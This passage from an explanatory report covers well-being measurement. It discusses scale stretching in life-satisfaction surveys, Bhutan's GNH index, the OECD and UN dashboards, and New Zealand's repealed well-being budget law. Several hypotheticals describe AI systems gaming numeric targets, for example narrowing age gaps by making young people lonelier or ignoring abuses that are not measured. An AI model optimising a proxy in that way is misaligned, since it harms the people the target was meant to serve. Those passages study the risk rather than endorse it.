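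They applied their method to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, assuming that memory errors are the same on average however far back people look. The corrected series rises roughly in line with GDP, health and education, and the paradox disappears. According to Harrison, an earlier version of their work put satisfaction in the latest period 80% to 140% above the reported level, depending on the assumptions. That range is too wide for the corrected series to replace the official one. But the results do mean that fifty years of flat reported scores are poor evidence that growth did nothing for people.

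Raw averages can also miss sudden changes. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion, as in 2018. Prati and Senik corrected the scores and found a large fall. If they are right, a government that relied on the raw average would have missed the war's effect on life satisfaction.

Harrison tested whether the scale has stretched with a method that does not depend on memory. If it has, a misfortune that once lowered someone's score by a full point should now lower it by less, just as a table measures fewer units on a stretched ruler. He examined about 650,000 observations from a German survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 1991 and 2022. Across five events (unemployment, separation, a partner's death, a new relationship and moving in together), the average effect on life satisfaction scores fell by about 35%. If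 the events matter as much as they used to and the bottom of the scale has not moved, a German average of about 7.4 in recent years would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

That result depends heavily on the first of those conditions, but losing a job may actually hurt less than it did in 1991. A stretched scale should also have shrunk the measured effects of separation and bereavement, yet neither showed a clear decline. Harrison replies that the estimates for those events are imprecise. For bereavement in 2020–2022, the data are compatible with anything from a 47% fall to a 72% rise. He thinks rescaling is more likely than a general loss of sensitivity to life events, for which he sees no obvious reason.

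Bond and Lang raise a more basic objection to the debate. In the working-paper version of their article, they argue that whether the Easterlin paradox exists depends on the shape of the hidden distribution of happiness. The paradox may exist if happiness follows a bell curve and vanish if it follows a lopsided one, or the other way round.

### Which comparisons hold up?

Findings of large effects in large groups are the least likely to be overturned by stretching the scale. In the American data, no stretching, however extreme, makes unemployed people appear more satisfied than otherwise similar people with jobs. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that 95% of the main results with p-values below 0.001 stay significant however the scale is stretched. About 85% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance with ordinary unevenness in the scale.

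Following the same people over a short period also helps, because each person's way of using the scale stays partly the same between interviews. Benjamin and colleagues repeated their calibration questions after a median of seven weeks. Nearly 90% of the variation in how much of the scale people used was persistent, but only about 55% of the variation in how high they tended to answer. A comparison group removes more of the problem. If a council interviews people on a loneliness programme and similar people who are not on it in the same month, any change in scale use that affects both groups equally cancels out. A change caused by the programme itself does not, for instance if new friends raise participants' standards for a good social life.

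It is much riskier to compare averages measured decades apart, to rank groups whose averages are close but whose spreads differ, or to say that one effect is exactly three times another. Comparing two individuals is riskier still. Benjamin and colleagues found that estimates of one person's corrected score are biased and noisy when based on only a few calibration questions, so they correct statistics for groups instead.

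### Small differences in automated decisions

An AI system that allocates services has to compare individuals. Suppose Anna and Brian are among the 10,000 older residents in the city with the visiting scheme, and the system offers a visit to anyone who scores below 40 out of 100. They are equally satisfied with their lives, but Anna answers 30 and gets a visitor, while Brian answers 45 and does not. If the city instead tells the system to send visitors where they raise scores the most, Anna still gets priority, because an improvement that adds 20 points to her score adds only 15 to Brian's.

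Brian's habit of giving high answers has little effect on the city's yearly survey, because other people have the opposite habit. These habits don't cancel out in the visiting list, for which the system makes 20,800 allocations a year. Asking Brian again would only partly correct the mistake, because much of a person's habit persists from one interview to the next. Benjamin and colleagues also found that age, income, education and marital status all predict how people use a scale, so some groups could receive fewer visits than others with the same needs, although habits vary much more within groups than between them.

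A minister comparing two programmes can see that the difference is small and look for other reasons to choose. A system that ranks 10,000 people and stops at the 400th always leaves someone just below the line, often by a smaller margin than the scale can reliably measure. The city could rerun the ranking with different distances between the steps of the scale, within the range Kaiser and Lepinteur observed, and see whose place on the list changes. Staff could then decide those cases using what they know about the people, such as whether anyone else visits them.

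## How does Bhutan calculate Gross National Happiness, and how does it steer policy and AI?

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of about 800,000 people, measures well-being with a Gross National Happiness (GNH) index that combines 33 indicators. Life satisfaction has less than 4% of the weight. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck introduced the idea of GNH in the 1970s, and the 2008 constitution requires the state to create conditions in which people can pursue it. The index mostly measures such conditions, including health, schooling and trust in neighbours, so a person can count as happy while feeling miserable.

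### Nine domains and 33 thresholds

The indicators fall into nine equally weighted domains. Each indicator has a sufficiency threshold, the level that counts as enough. The table gives one example from each domain, using the definitions in *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023).

| Domain | Example of an indicator | What counts as enough | Share of the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological well-being | Life satisfaction | 19 on a scale from 5 to 25 | 3.7% |
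| Health | Healthy days | 26 in the past month | 3.3% |
| Time use | Sleep | Eight hours | 5.6% |
| Education | Schooling | Six years | 3.3% |
| Culture | Cultural participation | Six days of community events in the past year | 3.3% |
| Good governance | Political participation | Intends to vote, and went to a local meeting in the past year | 4.4% |
| Community vitality | Donation | Gave 10% of household income and volunteered for three days in the past year | 3.3% |
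| Ecology | Wildlife damage | No crops damaged or land left idle because of wild animals | 4.4% |
| Living standards | Household income | About 33,000 ngultrum per person a year (a little over $400) | 3.7% |

Sleep counts for more than life satisfaction because the time use domain has only two indicators, sleep and working hours. Within a domain, the designers gave more weight to indicators they considered more reliable. A person's rating of their own health makes up 10% of the health domain, while their number of healthy days makes up 30%.

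A person who habitually gives low ratings may still miss the life-satisfaction threshold, but many other thresholds, such as six years of schooling, do not depend on how people use a rating scale.

Statisticians score a person by adding up the weights of the indicators in which she reaches the sufficiency threshold. She counts as happy if the total is at least 66%, and as "not yet happy" otherwise. The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) illustrates this with Karma Lhadon, a 70-year-old widow who farms. She cannot read, her income is low, and monkeys and boar often destroy her crops, which upsets her. She is also healthy, very spiritual and part of a lively community, and she scores 71%. If she had less than six years of schooling, falling short on the indicators for literacy, schooling, income, crop damage and negative emotions would take 16.7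 points off her score, about half of the 34 she can lose and still count as happy.

The 2008 version of the index was much stricter. It had 72 indicators, and people had to have enough in every one to count as happy. Nobody did, according to *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2012). The researchers cut the list to 33 indicators for the 2010 survey and chose the 66% threshold after consulting officials and others. The share of people counted as happy depends heavily on that threshold. In 2022 it was 48.1%, but it would have been 93.6% with a threshold of 50% and 9.5% with one of 77%.

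### From individual scores to a national index

The formula adapts a method for measuring poverty by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, which counts how many deprivations each person suffers:

GNH index = share of happy people + (share of not-yet-happy people × their average score)

In 2022, 48.1% of people were happy. The other 51.9% had an average score of 57.9%, so the index was:

0.481 + (0.519 × 0.579) = 0.781

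A person who reaches 66% is considered happy and counts as 1 in the national average, whatever her exact score, while anyone else counts only as her score. The index would therefore reach its maximum of 1 if everyone reached 66%, even if every person still lacked a third of the conditions.

As a result, some improvements raise the index far more than others. Suppose the government gives three people better housing, which is worth 3.7 points to each.

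| Score before | Score after | Contribution before | Contribution after | Gain for the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43.7% | 0.40 | 0.437 | 0.037 |
| 63% | 66.7% | 0.63 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 78.7% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Giving the same house to the person just below the line raises the index ten times as much as giving it to the person at 40%. The index also doesn't change when someone loses ground but stays above the line. A woman who fell from 90% to 67%, for example, would have lost seven or eight indicators of average weight.

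The threshold for each indicator has a similar effect. Raising a sick man's healthy days from 5 to 25 a month adds nothing to his score, while raising another person's from 25 to 26 adds 3.3 points.

The designers wanted the index to direct attention to the people who lack the most. Ura and colleagues also argued in 2012 that it gives ministries a reason to deliver services, because their work will show up in the next result. But a ministry that cared only about the result would start with people just below the threshold for counting as happy, and would reach people with a long-term illness or disability late. Only 14% of people with such an illness or disability counted as happy in 2022. The rest had an average score of about 51%, so a typical person among them would have to meet about five more indicators to count as happy. These figures are rough because the survey included fewer than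 100 people with a long-term illness or disability. To counter the incentive to help the easiest cases first, Ura and colleagues advise officials to look beyond the headline number and study which conditions the not-yet-happy lack.

### What has changed since 2010

In 2022 the Centre interviewed 11,052 people aged 15 and over in all 20 districts. The average interview took a little over an hour and a half, compared with four to seven hours for the 2006 pilot questionnaire. The Centre intends to run a survey every three to five years, but the latest, in 2022, came seven years after the previous one.

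Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022. Between 2010 and 2022, the share of happy people grew from 40.9% to 48.1%, and the share in the lowest group, who score below 50%, fell from 10.4% to 6.4%. Housing, income, schooling, literacy and public services improved most after 2015, and people reported more positive emotions despite the pandemic. Mental health, healthy days, and cultural and political participation got worse.

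An official who looked only at the national figure would also miss that life in the towns had become worse by Bhutan's own measure. Between 2015 and 2022 the urban index fell from 0.811 to 0.796, though it stayed above the rural index, which rose from 0.731 to 0.771.

The 2022 index is probably too low because women were overrepresented in the sample. They had a lower index than men (0.762 against 0.814) and made up 62.7% of the sample after weighting, but only 47.5% of the population aged 15 and over. Using each sex's true share of the population would raise the national index to about 0.789. The 2015 sample had fewer women, so the real improvement since then may be somewhat larger than the published one.

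Income and GNH often diverge. Thimphu, the capital, has the highest household income per head of any district but ranks tenth of 20 on the index. The index classified 41% of the richest fifth of Bhutanese as not yet happy and 29.2% of the poorest fifth as happy. Some of this divergence results from the index's design, because income has only 3.7% of the weight and income above the threshold adds nothing to the score.

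### The official code of conduct as an indicator

One of the culture indicators is Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of etiquette and conduct. To pass, a person has to call the code important and say that its practice has grown stronger in recent years. In 2022, 31% of people passed, a lower share than for any other indicator except knowledge, which covers subjects such as local legends and the constitution.

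The second condition is odd because it concerns society rather than the respondent's own life. A man who follows the code faithfully still fails if he thinks his neighbours are neglecting it. When the researchers chose the indicators for 2010, they discarded other questions because those were about society too. Ura and colleagues explained that people's opinions about trends in Bhutan might have no strong link to their own happiness.

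The first condition builds an official view of good citizenship into the measure. A woman who considers the code unimportant loses 2.2 points, and if she never prays or meditates and gives no thought to karma, she loses another 3.7 for spirituality. She can still count as happy, because the 66% threshold allows for different ways of living. But the government could raise the index by persuading her to value the code, without improving anything else in her life. This is sensitive because Bhutan has promoted a uniform cultural identity since the 1980s, and thousands of Nepali-speaking Bhutanese fled or were expelled from the country.

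### Emigration

A shortage of jobs is leading more young Bhutanese to look for work abroad, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Bhutan* (2026), which covers February 2023 to January 2025. It says emigration to countries such as Australia is significantly affecting the economy and society. Yet people aged 15 to 39 were the happiest age group in the 2022 survey. An even larger share of people looking for work counted as happy, at 59.9%, compared with 51.9% of people working outside farming.

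Ura and colleagues suggest that support from family and community may explain the result for the unemployed, and they warn that the sample was not designed to represent occupations. The choice of indicators may also contribute, because none of the 33 indicators measures whether a person has a job. The work indicator requires only that a person work no more than eight hours a day, a condition that unemployed people can easily meet. Satisfaction with one's occupation is only one of five parts of the life-satisfaction score.

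The income threshold also means the index doesn't capture the appeal of higher pay abroad. Once a household has about 33,000 ngultrum per person a year, the index counts a clerk's salary in Thimphu and a much larger one in Sydney as equally sufficient. A young man with enough in most domains may still leave to earn more, so emigration doesn't prove that the index was wrong about his life in 2022, but it does suggest that a high score is a poor guide to whether people see a future for themselves in the country.

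Emigration can also change the index directly, because the survey covers only people living in Bhutan. The average falls if a graduate who counts as happy moves to Australia and rises if someone with a score of 45% leaves, even if nobody's life has become better or worse.

### Screening draft policies

Bhutan also uses GNH to appraise policies and projects. The 2008 index helped officials develop screening tools that use the concerns behind GNH as a checklist. An official assessing a new road would have to consider its possible effects on community life and the environment, as well as how much time it would save.

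In the usual version of the best-known story about screening, senior officials at first favoured joining the World Trade Organization, then scored membership against GNH and turned against it. If that is accurate, the checklist made them consider effects they had overlooked, but it could not measure how large those effects would be. The survey records how people live now, so screening a new policy depends on officials' forecasts, and two groups of officials could score the same proposal differently.

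Ura and colleagues, who designed the Gross National Happiness (GNH) Index, proposed it for monitoring and as an aid to appraisal, but not for optimisation. They wrote in 2012 that it cannot include every relevant aspect of GNH and that policymakers also need detailed analysis of each programme, suited to local conditions.

GNH does not always set the government's priorities. The government once based the key results in its national plans on the index, but the five-year plan for 2024 to 2029 concentrates on economic growth and aims to make Bhutan a high-income country by 2034. When the plan was still a concept note, Ura and colleagues asked where GNH should stand in it and argued for keeping people's quality of life at the centre of the recovery from the pandemic.

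### "AI for GNH"

The GovTech Agency's *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (2025) has "AI for GNH" on its cover and "GNH-Centric Design" as its first guiding principle. This principle prioritizes AI applications that contribute to well-being across the four pillars of GNH (socio-economic development, culture, the environment and good governance). The pillars are older and broader than the nine domains, and almost any useful public project would fit under at least one of them.

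The strategy covers eight areas, including farming, tourism, health and public services. Its proposals include systems that help doctors detect tuberculosis and cancer, warnings of floods from glacial lakes, and virtual assistants that answer citizens' questions at any hour. They also include translation and speech technology for Dzongkha, the national language. The agency hopes that digitised texts and oral literature will make it possible to build Bhutanese values, including GNH, into AI agents.

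None of the 33 GNH indicators is used to judge these projects. The overall goal is to reach Level 4 of an AI maturity model from Gartner, an American research and advisory company, by the end of the current five-year plan. At that level, an organisation uses AI throughout its work with "measurable business value". The model describes how widely and effectively an organisation has adopted AI, so a ministry could move up the scale with a system that saves staff time without making citizens healthier or safer.

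Individual projects will have performance indicators in the annual work plans of the agencies that run them, but the strategy does not require any of those indicators to come from the GNH index. The GovTech Agency will review progress every year and the whole strategy after five years. According to the strategy, Bhutan has no comprehensive oversight of AI, no measures to prevent harms such as bias and breaches of privacy, and no dedicated AI budget. The strategy proposes a national governing body, ethical guidelines and a review of existing laws.

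In January 2026, about 15 officials, policymakers and educators took part in Canadian-backed consultations on AI governance. The organisers are preparing a document to guide AI policy in five South Asian countries. A Canadian professor involved said the discussions aimed at frameworks in line with Bhutan's AI strategy and GNH, according to *Five South Asian countries collaborate on AI governance framework* (2026), a report by the national broadcaster, BBS. The report mentions workshops on the ethical and practical use of AI, but no plan to test AI systems against GNH indicators.

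Such a test would be fairly simple for some projects. The strategy proposes camera traps and drones that track wild animals, partly to reduce conflict. If one of these systems warned farmers of approaching boar, the agency could judge it by the wildlife-damage indicator, which already records whether animals have harmed a household's crops.

The national survey would help little, though. It reached an average of about 44 people in each town or gewog (a group of villages). If half of them reported damage, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, and the next survey might be years away. The agency would have to ask more farmers the same question before and after the system arrived, and compare them with farmers in similar villages without it. It would also need to ask how much of the crop they had lost, because a household that used to lose half its harvest and now loses a tenth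 still fails the indicator.

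## How do the OECD, the United Nations and New Zealand use sets of well-being indicators?

The OECD, the United Nations' expert group and New Zealand have mostly presented their well-being indicators side by side in a dashboard, whereas Bhutan combines its indicators into one index. The OECD uses its dashboard to compare its member countries, and UN member states are negotiating over a dashboard that every country could publish. New Zealand tied well-being to its national budget by law in 2020, then repealed the requirement in 2026.

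### The OECD's framework

The OECD's framework covers current well-being, inequalities, and resources for the future. Current well-being has eleven dimensions. Three are material (income and wealth, jobs, and housing), and eight concern quality of life: health, education, work-life balance, social connections, civic engagement, the environment, safety and subjective well-being. Inequalities are the gaps between groups, such as men and women, in each dimension. The resources for the future are natural, human, social and economic capital. A country that cuts down its forests to pay for higher wages may raise current well-being, but it loses natural capital.

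The sixth edition of the OECD's *How's Life?* (2024) applies the framework with more than 80 indicators. Incomes and jobs held up well through the pandemic and the rise in the cost of living. By 2022 average household income, adjusted for inflation, was not significantly below its pre-pandemic level in any member country, and employment was at a record high in early 2024. But life expectancy fell by almost half a year during the pandemic. Worry and sadness increased in many countries, and in 2023 almost 30% of people had a lot of physical pain. In a third of countries, housing costs overburdened a larger share of poor households than in 2019. Like any dashboard, this set of indicators doesn't show whether life became better or worse overall.

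A narrowing gap between groups can also reflect either improvement or decline. Most gaps between men and women and between age groups have shrunk over the past decade. Women's sense of safety when walking alone at night rose faster than men's. But the age gaps in subjective well-being and social connections shrank because young people, who had been doing better, had the largest declines. An AI system whose only goal was to narrow such gaps could succeed by making young people lonelier, so its target would also have to include each group's level of well-being.

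### Weights chosen by visitors to a website

*What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) gives two reasons why the OECD does not combine the indicators in its dashboard into one number. Statisticians lack some of the information they would need, and any choice of weights could be controversial. In 2011 the OECD launched a website that lets visitors choose the weights.

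The OECD's *Better Life Index* asks each visitor to rate the importance of eleven topics from 0 to 10, then turns the ratings into weights:

weight of a topic = its rating ÷ the sum of all the ratings

If a visitor rates knowledge and skills 10 and each of the other ten topics 5, the ratings add up to 60. Knowledge and skills then gets 10 ÷ 60, or 16.7% of the weight, and every other topic gets 8.3%. Rating every topic 10 produces the same index as rating every topic 5.

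The website has 24 indicators in different units, such as dollars and years, so it converts each of them to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

For harms such as homicide, it subtracts the result from 1. It then averages the one to three indicators within each topic and applies the visitor's weights.

On this scale, a country's score depends on how other countries are doing. Suppose life expectancy is 81 in one country, 75 in the lowest-ranked country and 85 in the highest. The first country scores (81 − 75) ÷ (85 − 75) = 0.6. If life expectancy in the lowest-ranked country rises to 77, the first country's score drops to 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, although its own life expectancy hasn't changed. This is harmless on a website for comparing countries, but if a government rewarded an AI system for raising the country's score, the system would lose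 points whenever the lowest-ranked country improved.

Between 2011 and 2017, when ratings ran from 0 to 5, about 130,000 visitors shared their weights with the OECD. Balestra and colleagues found that health received the most weight, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. Income came ninth, ahead of only community and civic engagement. People over 55 gave health about 0.8 percentage points more weight than people under 25 did, and income about 0.8 points less. Men gave income about 0.6 points more than women did. These differences are small, since equal weights would give each topic 9.1%.

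Most of the disagreement was between people with similar backgrounds. In the 2014 data, sex, age, region and conditions in the visitor's country together explained no more than about 2% of the variation in the weight given to any topic. Careless answers may explain some of the remaining variation. Still, giving each age group or region its own weights would do little to match an AI system to what individuals say they want.

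The visitors were also unlike the general population. Only 41% were women, 57% were aged 15 to 34, and 3% were 65 or older. Balestra and colleagues think most were highly educated. The website could not detect when the same person submitted weights twice. If the city with the home-visiting scheme took its weights from this website, people under 35 would largely decide what matters for residents over 75.

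Even a representative sample would not reveal what trade-offs people would accept, because visitors rate topics without having to choose between them. A woman who gives education a 10 and health a 5 has not said how much illness she would accept for better schools. Visitors also tended to give more weight to areas of life they were already satisfied with, including health, housing and jobs. They may have put more effort into what they valued, or come to value what they had. In the second case, a government that followed their weights would pay too little attention to what people lack.

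### The United Nations' 31 indicators

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP divided the dashboard in its May 2026 report into four components.

| Component | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles (peace, human rights and respect for the planet) | 5 | Deaths in conflict; greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Healthy life expectancy; life satisfaction; loneliness; fine particles in city air |
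| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%; women's hourly earnings compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people; young people not in work, education or training |

Nearly half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, and many countries therefore already collect data on them. The group included only outcomes and left out things that help a society do well, such as research and innovation.

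It also warned that some abuses, including torture and forced disappearances, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and called for institutional safeguards alongside the numbers. An AI system that maximised the 31 indicators would have little reason to avoid such abuses unless someone prohibited them separately.

The dashboard has the same difficulty with mixed results as the OECD's. Suppose an AI system has forecasts of all 31 indicators under two plans, and may choose a plan on its own only if that plan is better on every indicator. If each plan were equally likely to be better on each indicator, independently of the rest, the system could choose in about one case in a billion. Real indicators often move together (healthier people also tend to be more satisfied, for example), so one plan is better on every indicator more often than that. But plans compete for the same budget, and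 money a city spends on cleaner air is not available for reading lessons, so most real choices would go back to officials.

### Two ideas for a headline number

The UN group wanted a headline number to accompany the dashboard, partly because much of GDP's influence comes from its being a single figure. Its members could not agree on one, but they outlined two possibilities.

One is household disposable income per person, adjusted for inequality. The adjustment would raise the figure for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lower it for the rest. The group left the exact measure open. A simple version would use the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all:

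adjusted income = income × (1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − reference Gini)

With a reference Gini of 0.4, a country with an income of $20,000 per person and a Gini of 0.3 would score $23,333. A richer but less equal country, with $22,000 per person and a Gini of 0.5, would score $18,333. Governments could calculate this score soon because the data are widely available, but it would leave out health, safety and everything else on the dashboard that has no direct effect on incomes.

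The broader alternative starts with the same adjusted income and reduces it whenever a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median, in health, environmental quality or another dimension. The size of each reduction should reflect how much people care about that dimension. Researchers have estimates of this for life expectancy but not for several other dimensions.

Higher income could still make up for harm under this index. If dirty air lowered a country's score by 10%, the government could restore the score by cleaning the air or by raising adjusted income by about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). An AI system that maximised the score would choose whichever was cheaper. It also could not raise the score by extending lives in a country already above the health benchmark, much as Bhutan's index gives no credit above its thresholds.

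### The negotiations in November 2026

Governments are as divided over the headline number as the experts were. In September, after more than 160 submissions, the United Nations (2026) circulated a paper to member states reporting that some want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single composite index. The talks resumed on 10 November, led by Spain and Malaysia. Their roadmap starts with thematic discussions and consultations, followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

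An unofficial summary of the first consultation in May, *First Open UN Consultation on the Beyond GDP Framework*, describes further disagreements. Developing countries wanted the new measures to influence who receives loans on favourable terms, but some other countries opposed this. Russia, China and Pakistan resisted indicators such as loneliness, while Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom welcomed them. If the summary is right, a target that every country accepts might have to leave out how people say they feel.

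Some countries began work on indicators before the resolution. At a UN event in July, Mexico said it had mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and Britain said it tracks 59 of its own. Britain changed its set after the pandemic to put more emphasis on inequality, including unpaid care.

### New Zealand's well-being budgets

New Zealand's Treasury has its own dashboard, the Living Standards Framework, with 12 domains that include health, housing and safety. *Public Finance Act Submission*, by the campaign group Wellbeing Economy Alliance (WEAll), dates the framework to 2010. John Key was then prime minister, so the framework began under the centre-right National Party, which later led the repeal.

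In 2019 Grant Robertson, finance minister in New Zealand's Labour-led government, presented the first Wellbeing Budget. According to Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*, the thinking behind it was that too many people were being left behind even though the economy was growing and material living standards were high. The Budget's best-known priority was mental health. It funded new support for people with mild and moderate problems, as well as measures against family violence and child poverty. A separate 2018 law already required governments to measure child poverty, set targets for reducing it and report on it in every Budget.

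Robertson's government then wrote the approach into the Public Finance Act, which governs how New Zealand raises and spends public money. As Edwards (2025), in *Era of Wellbeing Budgets is over*, recounts, the amendment came the year after the first Wellbeing Budget. According to the New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), the 2020 amendment placed three duties on the finance minister and one on the Treasury:

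- Before each Budget, the minister had to state the well-being objectives that would guide it.
- The minister had to explain how those objectives would support long-term well-being.
- Alongside the Budget, the minister had to explain how the objectives had guided decisions.
- Every four years, the Treasury had to publish a report on well-being in New Zealand.

The objectives had to relate to social, economic, environmental or cultural well-being, or to anything else the government thought would support long-term well-being. Ministers could therefore choose almost any objective, and they did not have to name an indicator or a level to reach.

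The coalition that took office in 2023 under Christopher Luxon of the National Party used that freedom. In the New Zealand Government's *Budget 2026*, it declared that its general goals of a stronger economy, better public services and tighter control of spending were also its well-being objectives. The New Zealand Government's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026) repeats this to meet the duty to explain how well-being had guided the Budget. Ministers had done the same in 2024. A law that a government can satisfy by relabelling its existing goals has little influence on spending, although ministers could argue that higher incomes and better hospitals do more for well-being than anything else a government can provide.

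### CBAx, a spreadsheet of nearly 300 prices

New Zealand's Treasury also has a tool for weighing different kinds of benefit against each other, a cost-benefit analysis spreadsheet called CBAx that it introduced in 2015. According to Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis*, a paper urging British governments to adopt something similar, CBAx gives values for nearly 300 effects that a policy might have across the framework's 12 domains. These effects include quality-adjusted life years and WELLBYs, and the Treasury updates the values every year.

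An agency that wants money from the Budget enters in a spreadsheet what its proposal would cost, whom it would help or harm, how much it would change their lives, and what would happen without it. The spreadsheet can project the effects over up to 50 years. It discounts later effects and calculates the net benefit and the return on investment.

Unlike a dashboard, CBAx can rank two proposals with mixed effects, but the ranking depends on the prices assigned to those effects. Suppose a rural bus service is worth $300,000 before counting its emissions of 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The service has a net benefit of $100,000 if each tonne costs society $100, but a net loss of $100,000 if each tonne costs $200. CBAx includes low, central and high prices for emissions, so officials can see when a decision depends on which price they use.

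Carnegie UK reports that the analysis behind budget proposals improved after the Treasury introduced CBAx, mainly because agencies had to think more systematically about what a policy would do, and less because they put prices on the effects. It also reports that the tool tends to favour existing arrangements and understate effects on the environment, and that it can miss what several projects would achieve together. An AI system that used CBAx's prices as its objective would have the same weaknesses, but not the officials who now consider unpriced effects before advising ministers.

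### The repeal and the arguments over it

Parliament passed the Public Finance Amendment Act on 31 March 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The late-stage text of the New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) repeals the duties on well-being objectives and the Treasury's well-being report. It also deletes "and wellbeing" from the heading of the law's part on fiscal responsibility. None of those provisions concerned CBAx, which is older than the 2020 law.

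Nicola Willis, the finance minister, justified the plan in the National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) by arguing that a strong economy and better public services improve well-being. She said the Treasury should therefore concentrate on economic and fiscal advice and leave aside "hazy feel-good ideas". The Taxpayers' Union, which campaigns for lower spending, had welcomed the plan in *Goodbye Budget Vibes, Hello Real-World Value*. Its spokesman accepted that loneliness and housing quality matter, but said the minister could now focus on what she could control, such as debt.

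The Treasury's case was more technical. It found the well-being objectives hard to distinguish from the other priorities the minister had to state, and thought the well-being report partly duplicated other departments' work. It also considered making the law stricter by defining well-being and requiring objectives to be stated as outcomes for which governments would be accountable. It expected this to make the published information more consistent, but also to restrict future governments and so make them more likely to repeal the law.

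The Treasury also cited a 2024 article by Derek Gill in the journal of New Zealand's Institute of Public Administration. Gill concluded that well-being budgeting had made no appreciable practical difference to major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes. This is a serious criticism of the law, but weaker evidence against using well-being indicators at all. The law began in 2020, when the pandemic dominated public spending, and it never required ministers to put money where an indicator was worst, so New Zealand's experience doesn't show what a stricter law would have done.

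The Wellbeing Economy Alliance opposed the repeal, arguing that removing the requirement would weaken long-term, evidence-based budgeting and give up New Zealand's international lead. The Treasury noted that most respondents to a 2018 consultation had supported a legal duty to state well-being objectives, and that many had said it would need support from both sides of politics to last. The Treasury consulted only the public service, the Auditor-General's office and Parliament's clerks about the repeal. Its own review panel judged this consultation inadequate, although the public could comment later when a parliamentary committee examined the bill.

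The Labour Party promised to bring well-being reporting back. *Labour's Fiscal Strategy* argues that a government cannot claim to have managed the books well if unemployment rises and services get worse. Labour would use well-being measures alongside economic ones to check whether people have well-paid work, can pay their bills and are healthier. The strategy bases its argument on what such reporting could do in future and cites no past decision that the 2020 law changed.

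The November 2026 election has not settled the matter. Luxon's coalition won 65 seats, one short of a majority, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that he needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power. If he stays, the party that led the repeal will also lead the next government, but without a majority of its own.

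### If an AI system had used New Zealand's objectives

Suppose a New Zealand ministry had trained an AI system in 2021 to rank grant applications by the well-being objectives then in force, which included improving children's lives. After the change of government, officials could read the new objectives and adjust their advice the same week. The AI system would keep ranking applications by the old objectives until someone changed its target, which might require new data, retraining and a new contract with the supplier.

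The ministry could prepare for this by giving the target an expiry date, so that the system stops ranking applications unless each new government renews it. That would keep elected ministers in charge but would not protect programmes that take a long time to work. A parenting scheme that began in 2021 might not affect exam results until the late 2030s. If the next government's target were savings within three years, the system would recommend closing the scheme before anyone knew whether it had worked. A target that ministers could not change would save the scheme but would also stop voters from replacing a policy they had rejected.

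The ministry would also have had to make the objectives far more precise than they were in the 2020 law, with named indicators and a rule for trading them off. The Treasury thought a stricter law would be less likely to survive a change of government, and a detailed target for an AI system could have the same problem.

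## How does a single number weigh different goods and different people?

Fleurbaey (2026) argues in *On dashboards and indicators* that even a city that keeps its indicators separate on a dashboard may in effect be using a single number. If the city's decisions are consistent, they imply a ranking of outcomes that a single number can represent. Inconsistent decisions may lead the city to pay to give up some clean air for safer streets in spring, then pay again to reverse the trade in autumn.

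Whoever reduces well-being to a single number has to decide how much health is worth compared with trust, income or clean air, and how much one person's gain counts against another person's loss. These choices are separate, so two officials who agree on the value of health may still disagree about whether to help the sickest people first.

### Where the weights between goods come from

The simplest method is to give every good the same weight, as the Human Development Index (HDI) does for health, education and income. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls this transparent but "essentially arbitrary", because nothing shows that one unit of health equals one unit of education. The size of a unit also depends on the scale. Suppose a life expectancy of 85 scores 1. Each extra year adds 0.015 if 20 years scores 0, but 0.029 if 50 years scores 0, so a year of life counts for almost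 twice as much on the second scale even though the weights are the same.

Experts or members of the public can choose the weights instead. This makes the value judgements explicit, but the UN group warns that the result depends on how the organisers frame the questions and whom they invite.

Statistical methods derive weights from the data. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) criticises weights based on the opinions of researchers or survey respondents as arbitrary. One common statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the combination of indicators that captures most of the differences between places. If income, schooling and health rise and fall together across towns while loneliness varies on its own, the method gives most of the weight to the first three and very little to loneliness, even if loneliness greatly harms well-being. Decancq and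 Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, connect this problem to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be.

Preference-based weights come from what people choose, or from how strongly each good correlates with life satisfaction. If a quiet street and a 10% higher income raise satisfaction by the same amount, they get the same weight. This assumes that people's choices or survey answers are a reliable guide to what is good for them, and that researchers can separate the effect of the street from the effect of being the sort of person who lives there.

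The choice of weights can decide the result. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study by Becker and colleagues of the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas. Depending on the weights, any of 134 areas could come first.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

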